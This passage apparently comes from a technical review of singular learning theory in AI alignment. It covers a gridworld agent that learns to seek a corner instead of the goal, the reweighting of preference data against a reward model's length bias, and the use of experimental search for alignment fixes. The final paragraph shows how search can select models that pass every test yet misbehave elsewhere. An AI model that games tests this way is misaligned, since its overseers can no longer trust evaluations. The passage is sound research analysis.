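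Elliott and colleagues extend the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible average reward. They tested it on the mouse and cheese in a grid with 121 free cells. For their main measurements, they trained 25 networks with the cheese in the corner in 40 per cent of episodes and placed at random in the rest. The policy first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across these three stages, the average estimate of $\lambda$ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 while the regret fell, as the theory predicts. A developer who stopped training in the middle stage would have an agent that seeks the corner rather than the cheese.

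At one setting, some runs went through the middle stage and others skipped it. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how closely gradient descent follows the ideal learner, and Hoogland acknowledges the same gap. The researchers treat the Bayesian results as predictions to test on real networks.

### Reweighting preference data

The main application to post-training is patterning, which works backwards from a desired change in the model to a change in its training data. In *Patterning* (2026), $\lambda$ determines which of several algorithms with equal loss the ideal learner favours. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, were the first to apply the method beyond small models and synthetic tasks. They tried to remove a reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers.

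They sampled many weight settings close to the trained ones and recorded how the loss on each training pair varied together with the loss on a test set. If the two losses tend to fall together, giving the pair more weight in training should lower the test loss. The predicted response of a test loss $\phi$ to a pair with loss $\ell$ is

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell-L_n\big].$$

The covariance of two losses is closely related to the kernel. If the sampled weights varied equally in all directions, it would be proportional, to first order, to the inner product of the losses' gradients. But the weights vary less in directions where the training loss rises steeply. For the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the inner product is 0.6, and so is the covariance if each weight has variance 1. If the training data reduce the first weight's variance to 0.01, the covariance falls to 0.006, and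 the two examples should have almost no effect on each other.

Wang and colleagues computed these responses for 74,508 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter model. They then solved for new pair weights that should raise the loss on test questions where the better answer was longer or more formatted, and lower it where the better answer was plainer. The results below are averages over five runs, each retrained from the same starting model.

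| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer has more length or formatting | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers in the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Better answer is plainer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The new model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy barely changed. In one category, where the right choice was a full answer over a refusal, accuracy on the first kind of question fell by 44 points. Much of this drop came from 2,112 training pairs whose rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to their ordinary weight removed about two thirds of the drop.

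The new weights worked about as well for models of 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same Gemma family, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on the plainer answers, but the gain for a Llama model was only 2.8 points. The right change to the data therefore depends partly on the model, which counts against relying on a theory of data alone.

By the standard of Biderman and colleagues, this is a limited success at design. The method used linear response far outside the range where the theory justifies it, and Wang and colleagues describe its success there as an experimental finding. They also tried several targets and strengths before choosing one, and measured success on the same benchmark that defined the target. Computing the responses took about 2,000 hours of processor time. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features while the model runs, requires no retraining and improved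 other reward models by up to 13.2 points.

An outside test of the theory's measurements had mixed results. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B learns to match brackets during pretraining. At 154 points in training, they compared the geometry of the loss around each of 144 components with the effect of removing that component. Changes in a basic measure of curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removal, but mostly because both followed a trend across the whole model. Other geometric measures were more specific to individual components.

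Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way of estimating $\lambda$. With the usual settings, the sampling moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the settings are tight enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects only the assumed starting distribution. So $\lambda$, the theory's central quantity, can't yet be measured reliably on a real base model.

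### Prediction and search without a theory

Developers can also look for alignment fixes by experiment, without a theory. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to fix the early model's alignment failures. With the best one, the model nearly matched the alignment scores of Anthropic's production models.

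There is a strong practical argument for running experiments rather than waiting for theory. Experiments include the real data, the real optimizer and every training stage, all of which solvable models simplify. Repeating them also shows how much runs differ. If full-size runs are too expensive, developers can extrapolate from smaller or partly trained models. Biderman and colleagues report that checkpoints from partway through a run are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model will memorize, though still not accurate enough to identify the particular passages in advance.

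Extrapolation can fail when behaviour changes with size, as it did for catastrophic overtraining in OLMo and for emergent misalignment. Theory could help by identifying what has to stay the same for a small experiment to predict a large one, as it already does for some learning rates.

Another weakness of search is that it selects for high scores on whatever tests the developer has. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of producing a model that passes every test but misbehaves elsewhere, and that well-behaved models always fail a few tests. A search over 50 attempts then picks a misbehaving model 64 per cent of the time, and a search over 200 does so 98 per cent of the time. New kinds of tests would catch some of these models, but the developer would need to know which situations to test.
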